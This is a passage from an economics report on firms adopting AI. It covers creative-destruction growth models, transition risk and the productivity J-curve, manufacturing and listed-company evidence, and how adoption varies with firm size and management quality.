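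A δ of 5 percent is well below the rates in the studies that Syverson reviews, where a plant loses 20 to 40 percent of its productivity lead each year. If AI-based leads shrank that fast, a 1-point growth advantage would support a gap of only 2.5 to 5 points. Much of the measured loss, however, is probably measurement error and passing luck, such as one good year of orders. A lead that rests on better methods should last longer. The right δ for AI is unknown, and the long-run gap is very sensitive to it.

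AI may also change δ. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long a company's AI would take to uncover its competitors' valuable intellectual property in a future where AI exceeds human ability in most fields and any firm can use it. They also note that what an AI system has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so one machine can pass its skill to another by copying a file. An experienced employee's know-how is much harder to transfer. If AI doubled both the adopters' growth advantage and the speed of copying, the gap would still settle at 20 points.

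A constant Δg is also a strong assumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth more than what the economy does well. The same could happen inside a firm if AI takes over most of its research but every project still has to wait for laboratory tests or a regulator. Suppose the adopters' growth advantage starts at 1 point and fades by 5 percent a year, with δ also at 5 percent. The gap then peaks at about 7 points after 20 years and shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the fading growth effect leaves no larger a gap than a level effect would.

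### When every firm's research speeds up

If AI helps one firm on the quality ladder make discoveries faster, it also helps the next, so any lead ends sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) builds this into a growth model to study whether AI makes firms attempt bolder or more timid innovations.

In their model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. Combining distant ideas, as when physicists began to study financial markets, is less likely to work but gives a larger improvement when it does. A successful innovator holds a monopoly on the economy's one intermediate good until the next success. As in the ladder model, this monopoly is worth its profit divided by r + μ, where r is the interest rate and μ is the rate of displacement.

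Each attempt at an innovation involves many research tasks. AI does a given fraction of them at a lower cost than people would, and people do the rest. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a larger AI share raises the odds of success at every distance, and proportionally more for distant combinations. Anyone may enter research, so firms enter until the expected profit is zero.

A firm deciding how far to reach weighs three effects. Going slightly further raises the quality of a success by some percentage, h. It lowers the odds of success by another percentage, s. It also shortens the winner's reign, because a bold discovery opens up more opportunities for follow-up research and so draws in more rivals. The best distance is the one where the gain equals the two losses:

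h = s + (u/e) · μ / (r + μ)

Here u is the percentage by which a slightly longer distance increases the opportunities for later researchers, and e, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much research firms get in each other's way. The number of firms doing research then rises by u/e percent, and the rate of displacement rises with it. The last factor converts faster displacement into lost value. It is close to 1 when displacement is rapid, because the threat of displacement then accounts for most of the discount on future profits, and close to 0 when displacement is rare.

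AI lowers the penalty s, which favours distant combinations. It also raises μ, because each attempt is more likely to succeed and cheaper research attracts more firms. A higher μ increases the last term, the displacement penalty, which favours nearby combinations. The chosen distance falls if and only if, at the old distance, AI raises the displacement penalty by more than it lowers the penalty for lower odds of success.

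Solving the equations with the baseline values that Bazzichi and colleagues use for their simulation gives the following results.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | None | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for lower odds (s) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Penalty for faster displacement | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Sum of the two | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Quality gain from a success | 25.0% | 37.3% | 37.0% |
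| Average reign of a winner | 74 years | 24 years | 19 years |
| Growth per year | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

As the share of tasks done by AI rises from zero, firms aim further because their odds of success improve faster than the threat grows. The distance they choose peaks when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. Beyond that share, the threat grows slightly faster than the odds improve, so firms aim less far. Growth still rises because discoveries come more often.

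The retreat in this baseline is tiny, with the average success raising quality by 37.0 percent instead of 37.3. It is large with another set of parameter values, in which bold discoveries open up more opportunities for rivals and extra research firms get in each other's way less. There the distance peaks when AI does only about 25 percent of the tasks, and the model's equations imply that the quality gain from a success then falls from 22 percent to 7 percent when AI does everything. Without AI, the gain would be 16 percent. Growth keeps rising until AI does about 70 percent of the tasks, then falls because the greater number of discoveries no longer makes up for their smaller size.

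Neither set of values comes from data, and a reign of 74 years is far longer than firms usually keep a market. The simulations show that a reversal is possible, but not how likely it is. The reversal also depends on the assumption that bold discoveries open up more opportunities than timid ones. Without it, u would be zero, the displacement term would vanish, and more AI would always lead firms to aim further. Faster displacement alone does not discourage boldness in this model, because it reduces the reward for every innovation by the same proportion.

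### What bolder research depends on

Bazzichi and colleagues contrast their result with two models by the economist Joshua Gans that give a different order of events. In Gans's models, AI is good at filling the gaps between things people already know. Weak AI pushes researchers towards incremental work, and only very capable AI makes them more adventurous. Both theories could be partly right, because Bazzichi and colleagues focus mainly on competition and Gans on the AI's abilities.

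The cited evidence from science is also mixed. One study of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5 percent. A study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures were previously unknown. AI seems to have drawn researchers towards well-studied topics in the first case and towards new ones in the second. Neither study tests the displacement mechanism, because scientists don't lose a monopoly when a colleague publishes.

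Even where AI leads firms to aim further, they may still not aim far enough. Bazzichi and colleagues compare the distance firms choose with the one that would be best for society, holding the number of research firms fixed. Firms aim too near whenever a success raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 percent, a condition that nearly any real innovation would meet. This happens because a firm sees the follow-up research its discovery makes possible only as a threat, although the rest of the economy benefits from it. How much further firms should aim is much less certain. With the baseline values, the best distance for society has no upper limit once AI does more than half of the tasks, which suggests that the model's simple formulas become unreliable far from the distances firms choose.

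Two other assumptions affect how much AI raises growth in the model. The first is that the price of AI rises in step with wages, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to researchers. This probably understates the growth effect, because the price of computing has fallen steeply for years. The second is that cheap AI can partly make up for scarce researchers, which makes the growth effect larger. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks at a fifth of the cost of a person, research in the model costs 28 percent of what it did before. If every project needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, the cost would fall only to 36 percent, and even free AI could not reduce it below 20 percent.

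### A lone adopter and a world of adopters

Every firm in this model has the same AI, so there is no gap between adopters and non-adopters. Bazzichi and colleagues do not work out what would happen if only one firm had AI, but their equations can be used to do so. With their baseline values, a lone adopter that used AI for 80 percent of its research tasks would aim for a quality gain of about 50 percent, while its rivals aimed for 25 percent. Each of its attempts would succeed about as often as a rival's and cost a little over a quarter as much. Once all firms have the same AI, the target falls to 37 percent and competition removes the extra profit.

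This suggests that an adopter's growth advantage is largest when adopters are few. The two-group calculation held this advantage, Δg, fixed, but in a creative-destruction model it should shrink as rivals start to use AI in their own research. Adopters may have some protection because rivals need time to learn a new technology, a delay that Jo and Kim include in their model but Bazzichi and colleagues leave out. Chatterji and colleagues doubt that firms will keep much of the benefit if intelligence becomes cheap for everyone, since the profit from new ideas may go to the owners of whatever remains scarce. They argue that firms that can adjust at lower cost than their competitors will earn extra profits in the meantime.

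There does not yet seem to be a creative-destruction model in which firms choose whether to adopt AI, but economists have studied that choice in other frameworks. *Heterogeneous Firms and AI Adoption* (Brodzicki 2024) uses a standard trade model in which firms differ in productivity, adopting AI has a fixed cost, and some of the benefit spills over to firms that do not adopt. If AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, the gains are bounded. If its spread is exponential and self-reinforcing, adoption is expensive, and little of the benefit spills over, the economy becomes highly concentrated. Firms in this model do not displace each other through innovation, so it cannot show how adoption changes the rate of displacement.

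*Why generative AI can make creative destruction more creative but less destructive* (Norbäck and Persson, 2023) models entrepreneurs challenging an established firm, not long-run growth. The established firm applies machine learning to data that only it has, which makes it harder to displace. Entrepreneurs respond by taking more risk and trying more creative ideas, presumably because a modest improvement would no longer be enough to win. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, by contrast, AI can make research more timid by making leaders easier to displace. The outcome depends on whether AI helps challengers more than it helps established firms, which depends partly on who owns the data.

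The basic ladder model can show roughly how a firm would decide whether to adopt AI if it could choose. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year, the interest rate is 4 percent and the displacement rate is 0.2. If AI cut the firm's costs enough to raise its profit by 10 percent, adoption would be worth about $420,000, because the firm can expect to keep the extra profit for only five years. If AI has also sped up everyone's research and raised the displacement rate to 0.44, as in the earlier example where a new tool halved the cost of a success, the same saving is worth about $210,000. A firm facing an adoption cost of $300,000 would therefore adopt at the lower displacement rate but not at the higher one.

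That calculation assumes that adoption doesn't protect the firm's position. If using AI also kept challengers away, cutting the firm's displacement rate from 0.44 back to 0.3, the firm's value would rise by about another $940,000, far more than the cost saving adds. The incentive to adopt would then come mainly from the threat of displacement. A firm has good reason to adopt early if it expects AI to help it keep its market, but may reasonably wait for the price to fall if it expects only to save money.

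## What a firm risks when it adopts AI

Firms adopting AI don't know in advance what it will cost or what they will gain, although the report has so far assumed that they do. A firm may spend two years preparing a system that never works, or get it working only after a rival has taken its customers. Transition risk is the chance that a firm adopting AI loses output, money or its market while it adapts, or fails outright.

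### Where the losses come from

A firm pays some of the costs of adopting AI before it gets any return. A supermarket chain that wants AI to forecast its sales must first clean up years of records, connect its stores' computer systems, train its buyers and decide who may overrule a forecast. It has spent most of the money before it sees the first forecast.

Adoption can also break routines that worked. If the chain's experienced buyers leave and the forecasts are poor, its orders will be worse than before. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, mention that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced many employees with AI chatbots and then hired people again because the quality was low.

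Many AI projects are abandoned before they replace a routine. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17 to 42 percent in the year to late 2024. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its projects between the first trial and wider use. These figures predate today's much more capable models, and they do not measure what the failures cost, which may be very little if a company drops a pilot after three months.

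At a displacement rate of 0.2 a year, a firm has a 33 percent chance of losing its product to an innovating rival during a two-year AI project, even if the project goes perfectly. Fear of rivals can also cause projects to fail. IT Brief UK reports a survey by the software company Orgvue in which 57 percent of business leaders said they had deployed AI because competitors had, and that rushed projects had stalled or failed.

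### The productivity J-curve

In a J-curve, productivity falls after adoption and later rises above its old level. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) showed that measured productivity can follow this pattern even if the firm never becomes less efficient.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For two years it moves ten of them to building an online ordering system and teaching customers to use it. Recorded output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The system cost the firm $2 million in lost output, but the firm does not record it as an asset in its accounts. When the ten workers return to their old jobs, the system adds, say, $300,000 a year to output. Measured productivity is then 3 percent above its old level, because the return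 on the unrecorded system counts as productivity.

The same error affects growth rates. In slightly simplified notation, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's formula is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m · s · (gI − gK)

where s is recorded investment as a share of output, m is the value of the unrecorded investment that comes with each recorded dollar, gI is the growth rate of investment and gK that of the capital stock. If m is 3, s is 2 percent, investment grows by 30 percent a year and the stock by 10 percent, measured growth is 1.2 points a year too low. Once investment growth slows to 5 percent while the stock grows by 15 percent, measured growth is 0.6 points too high. When the two rates are equal the error disappears, even if the firm still invests a lot in things its accounts leave out.

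The paper estimates m from stock prices, on the reasoning that investors pay for a company's hidden assets as well as its recorded ones. A later version applied the method to computer hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. The effect of AI at that time was small but growing.

Measured TFP therefore probably understates the gap between adopters and other firms in the first years and overstates it later, when part of the measured gap is the return on unrecorded spending. Brynjolfsson now thinks the US economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the curve, according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The industry data give that view limited support so far. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found faster productivity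 growth in industries that had adopted more AI, but a few industries accounted for most of the recent gains, and adoption explained little of the shift in industries' contributions.

### Hidden investment and real loss

A firm can also lose output and get nothing for it. Machines stand idle while engineers reset them, staff make mistakes with unfamiliar software, and managers spend time on the project instead of customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for such adjustment costs, which rise more than proportionally when a firm invests faster. But their stock-market method combines these costs with hidden investment in one number, m, so it cannot separate the two.

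When a dip in output comes from investment in hidden assets, the later rise makes up for it on average, because firms in the model invest until the last dollar of spending creates a dollar of value. Output lost to confusion may bring no later gain. A firm's bank may be unable to tell investment from confusion, because cash falls by the same amount in both cases. A firm that is short of money can fail at the bottom of the dip even if its investment was sound.

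### A rule for when adoption pays

The following rule is an illustration, not a published result. A firm that adopts AI loses a share c of its profit for T years. With probability q the project then succeeds and raises profit permanently by a share b. Otherwise profit returns to its old level. Let ρ be the interest rate plus the displacement rate, so that a dollar expected t years from now is worth e^(−ρt) dollars today. Per dollar of annual profit, the expected loss is c(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ and the expected gain is q·b·e^(−ρT)/ρ. Adoption therefore pays when

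q·b·e^(−ρT) > c(1 − e^(−ρT))

Suppose the firm gives up 10 percent of its profit during the transition and a success adds 15 percent. The table gives the lowest success rate at which adoption pays.

| Length of transition | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.24 | ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 18% | 28% |
| 2 years | 23% | 41% | 68% |
| 3 years | 38% | 70% | never pays |

The middle column uses the earlier example's 4 percent interest rate and displacement rate of 0.2. Faster displacement reduces the gain much more than the cost because the gain comes later. For a firm earning $1 million a year and facing a two-year transition, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.35 cuts the present value of the losses only from $173,000 to $144,000, but it cuts the present value of a success from $741,000 to $213,000.

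A market where firms quickly replace each other therefore discourages long, disruptive projects the most. If AI speeds up everyone's research and raises the displacement rate to 0.44, as in the earlier example of cheaper research, the two-year project is unprofitable even if it is certain to succeed.

The rule optimistically assumes that a failed project does no lasting damage. If failure permanently cuts profit by 5 percent, perhaps because the firm loses good routines or good people, the success rate needed for a two-year project at ρ = 0.24 rises from 41 to 56 percent.

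### When adoption changes the displacement rate

Adoption may itself make it easier or harder for a rival to take the firm's product. Let ρ₁ be the interest rate plus the displacement rate during the transition, ρ₂ the same sum after a success, and ρ₀ the sum for a firm that never adopts or whose project fails. Adoption then pays when

(1 − c)(1 − e^(−ρ₁T))/ρ₁ + e^(−ρ₁T)·[q(1 + b)/ρ₂ + (1 − q)/ρ₀] > 1/ρ₀

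The first term is the firm's reduced profit during the transition, the second is its expected value afterwards, and the right-hand side is its value if it does nothing.

A small rise in a firm's vulnerability can greatly increase the success rate it needs to justify adoption, because a displaced firm loses all its profit, not just the 10 percent it gave up. With a two-year transition and a normal displacement rate of 0.2, a rise to 0.22 during the transition raises the required success rate from 41 to 77 percent. If the rate rises to 0.25, adoption never pays. But if success permanently lowers the displacement rate from 0.2 to 0.15, a 14 percent chance of success is enough to justify adoption.

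Not adopting AI may be risky too. Suppose rivals' use of AI raises the displacement rate to 0.25 for every firm except successful adopters, who stay at 0.2. A firm should then adopt if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If success did not protect adopters from the higher rate, the threshold would be 52 percent. Firms may therefore reasonably take on projects that will probably fail, so a high failure rate alone is not evidence that managers are making mistakes.

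### What happened in American factories

The most detailed evidence on early losses comes from US manufacturing. McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants. They asked about uses such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and about technologies such as machine vision, and combined the answers into an index of AI use. Only 23 percent of plants used any AI. A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. It measures their AI use in 2017 and their growth up to 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, so the results concern industrial systems that learn from a plant's data.

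In the 2021 survey, a plant whose AI index is one standard deviation higher has 1.33 percent lower TFP after adjustments for its use of older data tools, size, industry, management, age and capital. When the comparison adjusts only for older data tools, the same plant produces about 10 percent more value added, but adjusting for size and industry removes almost all of this lead. Better-run plants probably tend to adopt more AI, so the true TFP loss could be larger.

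To deal with this, the study uses an instrumental variable, which affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not affect its productivity in any other way. The variable is whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it, as about 12 percent did. The other plants used slightly more AI, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, but produced about 6 percent less value added with the same number of workers. If AI use caused all of that difference, raising it by a full standard deviation would have an effect about twelve times as large. On the same assumption, that increase would lower TFP by 44 percent and annual profit by about $11 million, as much as the average plant earns.

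A loss that large would rule out most adoption. Under the illustrative rule, a firm that gives up all its profit for two years must be certain of a permanent gain of at least 35 percent when ρ is 0.15, and about 100 percent when ρ is 0.35.

The 44 percent figure, however, applies to plants that would use AI heavily only if they happened to have the expertise. McElheran and colleagues put these at about 3 percent of the sample, so the figure does not describe the typical adopter. These plants probably had poor data for training an AI system, because they were 60 percent less likely than average to be highly digitalised. Plants that expected large benefits would have adopted anyway and hired the experts they needed, so the estimate does not include their results.

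The method also multiplies any error by twelve. A manager who has never seriously considered AI has no reason to complain about a lack of expertise, so the plants that did not name this barrier may include many unambitious ones that were less productive for other reasons. As a check, McElheran and colleagues looked at small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where a lack of expertise made no difference to AI use. It made no significant difference to productivity there either, as expected if it affects productivity only through AI. But these estimates are so imprecise that they are also consistent with the 6 percent difference in the full sample. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that adopting AI lowered productivity than there is for the size of the loss.

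Other results suggest that part of the loss is real disruption. Estimated the same way, AI use raised stocks of half-finished goods, which plants keep as a buffer when production is unreliable. Plants also bought more robots and cut their workforces. But a plant benefited when other plants in its firm used AI, so a multi-plant firm may lose less than its adopting plants do.

### Why older plants lost more

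The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old, where a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced TFP by 68 percent. Younger plants had no clear loss. The 55,000-firm dataset shows the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller. The estimates imply that AI use was associated with a gain of about 3 percent in value added at a five-year-old firm and a loss of about 2 percent at a 25-year-old one, with gains turning to losses at around 13 years.

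Older plants that adopted AI seem to have lost management practices that worked. Many factories rely on structured management, which means setting clear targets, tracking results and reviewing them with production workers. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that engineers could fix them for every shift. When older plants adopted AI, fewer of their workers knew the production targets or took part in reviews. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption lowered the structured management score by 0.83 standard deviations.

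An experiment in Indian factories had estimated how much such practices add to productivity. Combining the two results, McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lost practices alone would reduce TFP by 32 percent, or about half of the 68 percent. This overstates the share because percentage losses cannot simply be added; in log points, the practices account for 40 of 113, or about 35 percent. The calculation also assumes that practices raise productivity as much in an old American plant as in the Indian factories, although a similar calculation with US data gives nearly the same loss.

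This matters for which firms can catch up, because much of an old firm's productivity may lie in habits that a new system disturbs, and a young firm has fewer such habits to lose. Early losses were also smaller at firms whose strategy emphasised new products and new markets.

### Recovery, for those that survive

Firms that used one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in labour productivity by 2021. For the youngest firms, the gain in labour productivity was about 2 percent.

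For the average firm, this is a weak recovery. Between 2012 and 2017, the same amount of AI use was associated with a loss of about 2 percent in value added for given inputs. The two measures are not identical, but a gain of 0.3 percent in four years makes up only about a sixth of that loss. The J-curve predicts that gains will eventually exceed the losses, but the data end too soon to show whether they did.

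Survivorship bias may overstate even this recovery, because the calculation includes only firms still in business in 2021. Suppose 100 firms with a productivity of 100 adopt AI. Sixty rise to 115, twenty fall to 90 and stay open, and twenty fall to 80 and close. The average over all 100 firms is 103. Someone who studies the adopters a few years later finds only the 80 survivors, whose average is about 109, and concludes that AI raised productivity by 9 percent instead of 3.

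If adopters and non-adopters closed at the same rate and for the same reasons, the biases from studying only surviving firms would roughly cancel. But if adoption makes failure more likely, which is what transition risk means, the comparison makes adopters look better than they are. Acquisitions can have the opposite effect. If larger companies buy the most successful young adopters, the remaining ones look worse than adopters as a whole. McElheran and colleagues think their growth estimates probably still have some upward bias. The early losses may also be understated, because the 2012–2017 comparison covers only firms present in both years.

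Abandoned projects cause a similar problem. A firm that tries AI, loses money and gives up may answer a later survey as a non-adopter. Its loss then lowers the average for the non-adopters with which researchers compare adopters.

### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

More recent evidence comes from earnings calls. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used an AI model to find statements about the use of AI in the calls of 13,331 listed firms worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter once it reports using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, so the main estimates use 1,296 adopters, each matched to a similar firm in the same sector that never adopted.

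Before the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of the matched firms. Afterward it grew 1.6 points faster, though the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. About half of the later gain comes from slower headcount growth. Revenue growth was 0.7 points higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

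Rice and Guerrini read this as a J-curve that is starting to turn upwards. But the later period mixes early adopters, by then two or three years into their projects, with firms that had only just started. The change could mean the early adopters are recovering, or that firms lose less when they introduce generative AI than they did with older systems. If the second explanation is right, the losses in McElheran and colleagues' factories may be a poor guide to what a firm risks today. Revenue per employee can also rise without a gain in TFP, for instance when a company replaces staff with equally expensive AI services.

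The dip does not appear in every measure. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual reports from 2016 to 2025 to score the largest US listed companies on a five-step scale of AI adoption. Net profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee did not differ significantly with adoption. The study compares firms without estimating AI's causal effect. About two-thirds of the firms on the top two steps in 2025 were technology companies.

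*The Innovation Tax* (2026) also reports a J-curve in the returns of US banks. In the quarter before a bank first mentioned generative AI in its filings, its return on assets was about 0.10 points below that of comparison banks. In the quarter of the first mention, it was 0.30 points above. The paper attributes the dip to the cost of preparation. But a bank could hardly earn that much from a new system within three months, and the rise may instead reflect managers being more willing to talk about AI when results have improved.

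## Which firms adopt AI and what that does to the distribution

The rule for when adoption is profitable expressed every cost as a share of the firm's profit, so its result was the same for a corner shop and a supermarket chain. But many of the costs are no lower for smaller firms. Much of the bill for a sales-forecasting system is the same whether a retailer has three shops or three hundred.

### The adoption cutoff

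Suppose adoption costs a one-time sum F and then raises annual profit π by a share b for as long as the firm keeps its market. With an interest rate r and a displacement rate μ, the extra profit is worth bπ/(r + μ). Adoption therefore pays when

π > F · (r + μ) / b

If AI costs $300,000 and raises profit by 10 percent, and the interest and displacement rates are still 4 percent and 0.2, the firms that adopt it are those with annual profits above $720,000. If the displacement rate rises to 0.44, this cutoff doubles to $1.44 million. Faster creative destruction therefore means that fewer, larger firms adopt AI, unless adoption also helps a firm defend its market.

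Many models of technology include this cutoff. In Mileni Munari's model of automation, the most productive firms automate more because they can spread the fixed cost over more output. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) also includes a fixed cost of using AI.

Small differences in productivity can decide which firms adopt AI. In the trade model by Marc Melitz that Brodzicki extends, each firm sells its own variety of a product, and a more productive firm charges less and sells more. If the elasticity of demand is 4, so that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 4 percent, a firm that is 10 percent more productive earns 33 percent more profit. A firm only 11 log points less productive than one earning $1 million would earn $720,000, which would put it just at the adoption cutoff. Two nearly identical firms on either side of the cutoff then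 diverge in productivity, because only one gets the AI gain.

In Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti's model of copying, the least productive firms adopt because they give up the least when they replace their old technology. In the cutoff model, AI multiplies a firm's existing productivity, so the most productive firms gain the most. Whether adoption widens or narrows the spread of productivity depends largely on which model describes AI better.

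Spillovers to non-adopters in Brodzicki's model shrink the gap between adopters and non-adopters, but they also discourage adoption. If half of the 10 percent profit gain reached firms that did not adopt, paying for AI would add only 5 percent, and the cutoff in the example would rise from $720,000 to $1.44 million.

Adopters in the model also do not know how much they will gain, which can make adoption more attractive. With an elasticity of 4, a certain 10 percent productivity gain raises profit by 33 percent, but an even chance of gaining 20 percent or nothing raises it by 36 percent on average. A firm that can afford to lose the fixed cost may therefore prefer the gamble. Adopters that started out equally productive end up at different levels, and in Brodzicki's model these differences matter most for firms close to the productivity they need to survive, invest or export.

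### When firms wait for each other

A firm's gain from AI may also depend on what other people do. Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, models this at Kyoto University with entrepreneurs and workers who live for two periods. An entrepreneur spends a fraction α of first-period output on AI. Technology in the second period is

A₂ = A₁ · [1 + η(α − k)] if α ≥ k, and A₂ = A₁ if α < k

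Here η is the efficiency of the investment, and k is the threshold cost of the data infrastructure, legal compliance and reorganisation that a firm must pay for before it gets any benefit from AI.

The return on adopting AI also depends on workers' skills. Workers decide how much of the first period to spend training, and they train more if they expect firms to adopt AI and pay higher wages. More training makes AI more profitable because the firm gives up less output when it invests, since workers in training produce less, and because it later has more skilled workers to use the better technology.

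For example, let η be 2 and k be 10 percent of output, so that investing 20 percent raises productivity by 20 percent. Second-period output counts for two-thirds as much as first-period output. If workers train for a tenth of their time and become 20 percent more skilled, the investment costs 18 percent of a period's normal output and returns 16 percent, so firms do not invest. If workers train for a fifth of their time and become 50 percent more skilled, it costs 16 percent and returns 20 percent, so firms invest. Expectations of either outcome can be self-fulfilling. Suzusho finds that both outcomes can exist for intermediate parameter values, one with lasting growth and the other with none.

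The paper's formal condition for the high-growth outcome mistakenly evaluates the profit from investing exactly k, the threshold. The condition can never hold there, because a firm that invests only k has spent the money without gaining anything. In the example, a firm with well-trained workers has to invest more than about 17 percent of output for the investment to be profitable, while the threshold is 10 percent. The conclusion that expectations can decide the outcome still holds after the correction.

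Suzusho offers the threshold as an explanation of uneven adoption among both entrepreneurs and countries, but it explains differences among countries better. All entrepreneurs in the model start with the same technology, and every new generation inherits the best one available, so either all of them find it profitable to adopt or none does.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) shows what changes when firms differ. Firms in that model choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, and the second choice becomes more profitable as more firms make it. If each firm also has its own extra cost of making that choice, the share of firms x that do so must satisfy

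x = F(G(x))

where G(x) is the gain when a share x has chosen it and F is the fraction of firms whose extra cost is below that gain. The single threshold becomes a range of thresholds, one for each firm.

The same reasoning applies to whether firms adopt AI at all. Suppose that each additional 10 percent of firms adopting raises every other firm's gain by $1,000 a year, and that each $1,000 increase persuades another 5 percent of firms to adopt. Then 10 percent of firms draw in another 5, those draw in 2.5, and the process fades out at a total of 20 percent, including the first 10. If each $1,000 increase instead persuades 12 percent of firms, each round is bigger than the last and adoption continues until few undecided firms are left. An industry can therefore stay divided between adopters and non-adopters for years if firms' costs differ widely, while adoption can spread quickly if their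 costs are similar.

### Buyers, builders and firms in between

Surveys usually record only whether a firm uses AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that this lumps together very different activities, and that one firm often does several of them at once. He classifies each use of AI by whether the firm bought or built the system and whether competitors already use AI for the same purpose.

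| | Competitors already do this | New to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the AI | Adoption | Co-invention |
| Firm builds the AI | Internalisation | AI innovation |

The cutoff for adoption differs by use because each use has its own costs. Castellacci expects costs to rise with the novelty of the use and to be higher for building a system than for buying one. A firm with five employees may profit from a chatbot subscription, while only a very large firm might profit from training its own model.

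Light users buy a standard tool and use it much as their competitors do. Castellacci's examples are a law firm that subscribes to a contract-review service and a retailer that subscribes to a recommendation engine. The retailer's customers get the same benefit at rival shops, so firms buy such tools mainly to avoid falling behind. Any gap between firms that subscribe and firms that don't lasts only until the others subscribe too.

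Incumbents with a lot of data can get a more durable lead from the same tools. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG connected the software company SAP's AI assistant to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved around ninety minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's records. Someone also had to work out which of three million documents were worth including, and the amount of that work does not depend on how many consultants use the system.

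Developers build their own AI systems, often for reasons other than novelty. A grocery chain might build an ordinary recommendation engine because it does not want to share its customers' transactions with a vendor. A light user that wants to build its own AI needs data scientists and computing infrastructure, while one that wants to find a new use for bought AI depends more on knowledge of the business and on managers who can reorganise work.

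Many young firms built around AI are tiny, so a simple size cutoff does not explain which firms adopt it. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrandt Koning found that AI-native startups have fewer employees, fewer layers of management and a higher proportion of engineers than comparable firms. These startups have no old systems to replace or routines to disrupt, so their fixed cost of adoption is probably much lower. That would explain why adoption can be concentrated in both large firms and young ones, as Castellacci reports from earlier studies.

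Some firms may never adopt AI because they see no use for it. A lower cost would not bring them over the cutoff, because b in the formula is zero or their managers believe it is.

An average over such different adopters can be misleading. If nine in ten are light users who gained nothing over non-adopters and the tenth gained 20 log points, the average gain is 2 points, although no firm gained 2 points. Only 6 of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed compare firms that buy AI with firms that build it. One of them, by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli, found that adjusting for selection eliminated the productivity lead of buyers but not of builders.

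### Who adopts now

In the official data, AI adoption differs most clearly by firm size. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports, using data from Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) and the OECD, that about 20 percent of EU firms used AI in 2025, more than twice the share two years earlier. The rate was 52 percent among large firms and 17 percent among small ones. The countries with the highest adoption had about ten times the rate of those with the lowest.

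British data show a smoother slope. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated 2025 adoption rates from a regular Office for National Statistics survey.

| Employees | UK firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24.3% |
| 10–49 | 27.2% |
| 50–99 | 35.6% |
| 100–249 | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 44.4% |

Adoption rates are hard to compare between surveys because the questions differ. Alexander Bick and colleagues, whose work Castellacci cites, found that 7 percent of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent reported using it in any business function.

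The slope is consistent with the cutoff rule but doesn't prove it. A large firm has more departments where somebody might use AI, and the firm answers yes if even one does. If each department had a 5 percent chance of using AI, regardless of the firm's size, 5 percent of firms with one department would be adopters, and about 40 percent of firms with ten. The slope would be steep even with no fixed cost.

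Better-managed firms are also more likely to adopt AI. Coyle and colleagues used a separate survey that scored British firms' management in 2020 and asked about their technology in 2023. Among firms that thought AI was relevant to them, those that scored 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 were 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023, after adjusting for productivity, size, industry, age and other factors. AI use in 2023 cannot have caused the 2020 score, though ambitious owners might explain both.

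Management practices predicted the use of AI more strongly than they predicted the use of cloud computing, robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to adopt AI. This makes the losses in American factories look worse, because fewer workers knew their production targets after older plants adopted AI. Adoption may therefore damage some of the practices that help firms adopt AI.

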